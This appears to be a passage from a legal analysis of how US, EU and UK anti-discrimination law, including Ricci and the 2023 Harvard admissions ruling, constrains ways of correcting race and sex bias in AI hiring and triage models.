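Tamkin and colleagues left open whether anyone should correct a model that favours historically disadvantaged groups. US employers have less choice, because Title VII protects people of every race and both sexes. An employer that knows its model favours Black applicants because of their race therefore has a legal reason to remove the preference, but it must make sure the correction doesn't itself treat people differently by race.

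The leading case is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters promotion exams. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates and 32% of Black candidates passed, and the ten people eligible for the eight vacancies were all white. The city feared a disparate impact lawsuit and threw out the results. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. It held that discarding the results because of race was disparate treatment, unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that it would be liable for disparate impact if it kept them. Besides unequal pass rates, the city needed strong evidence that the exams weren't job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact.

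The court added that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity, so the timing of a change matters a great deal. With the hiring tool that penalised gaps in employment, an employer that tries the tool on old applications, finds the disparity and drops the penalty before anyone applies has good support in *Ricci*, but one that tells 525 people they have been selected, objects to the racial balance and starts again is in much the same position as New Haven.

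Using a person's race to correct a model's bias became legally riskier after *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023). The Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by giving some applicants an advantage because of their race. The ruling applied the Constitution and Title VI, so it doesn't directly govern private employers. It matters more to hospitals that receive federal money, because Title VI covers them. A hospital that raised every Black patient's priority by a fixed amount to offset a model's bias would be using race to decide how soon each person was seen, and its good intentions would probably not be a sufficient defence.

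### Before use or after scoring

Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In the audit by An and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored Black men an average of 0.30 points below similar white men. An employer that added 0.30 points to every Black man's score would probably break this rule, even though the adjustment would cancel the average measured bias. The adjustment would probably also go mostly to men who had lost nothing, because the average gap seems to come from a few men who lost five points each.

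| Remedy | How it uses race or sex | Likely position in US hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to ignore identity | Same sentence for everyone | Low risk |
| Deleting names and labels | Same deletion for everyone | Low risk |
| Editing activations | Group data to build the edit, then one formula for everyone | Probably lawful, but untested |
| Averaging scores under several labels | Same set of labels for everyone | Probably lawful, but untested |
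| Extra points or a lower cut-off for one group | Changes individual results by group | Generally forbidden |

Scholars disagree about the corrections in the middle of this range. In *Accountable Algorithms*, Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017) read *Ricci* as a warning against correcting an algorithm's results after the fact, and urged designers to build in fairness from the start. In *Affirmative Algorithms*, Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang (2020) argued more broadly that courts could treat many technical fairness methods as affirmative action if those methods use race at all.

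Pauline Kim (2022) replies to this kind of concern in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. She argues that designers make many choices when they build a model, so applicants aren't entitled to any one version as the neutral one. Choosing a less biased version for future applicants takes nothing away from anyone, unlike cancelling an exam that people have already passed. Deborah Hellman (2020) also argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that using race within an algorithm isn't always disparate treatment.

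Kim's argument is strongest when the aim is to stop race from affecting the score, as it is with the activation edit. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, some Black applicants would lose interviews because of the edit, but only interviews they had gained because of their race. The argument is weaker if a designer keeps adjusting a model until it selects equal shares of each group. A rejected applicant could then say that the employer chose the model because of how many people of each race it would select, and after *Students for Fair Admissions* a court might well agree.

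Employers could also try to defend a model's preference as affirmative action. Since *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court has allowed limited affirmative action plans that address a clear imbalance in traditionally segregated jobs. An accidental preference in a model isn't such a plan, and the 2023 ruling makes it less certain that the current court would uphold one.

European law also limits preferences for particular groups. In *Kalanke* (1995), the EU's Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women for jobs in which women were under-represented. Two years later, in *Marschall*, it accepted a similar rule that allowed for exceptions after an individual assessment. British law lets an employer prefer someone from an under-represented group over an equally qualified candidate, but not as a blanket policy. A model that automatically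 added points for women would be hard to defend under any of these rules. The activation edit would be much easier to defend. Karvonen and Marks built it from invented people, so a developer could do the same without collecting anyone's sensitive data.
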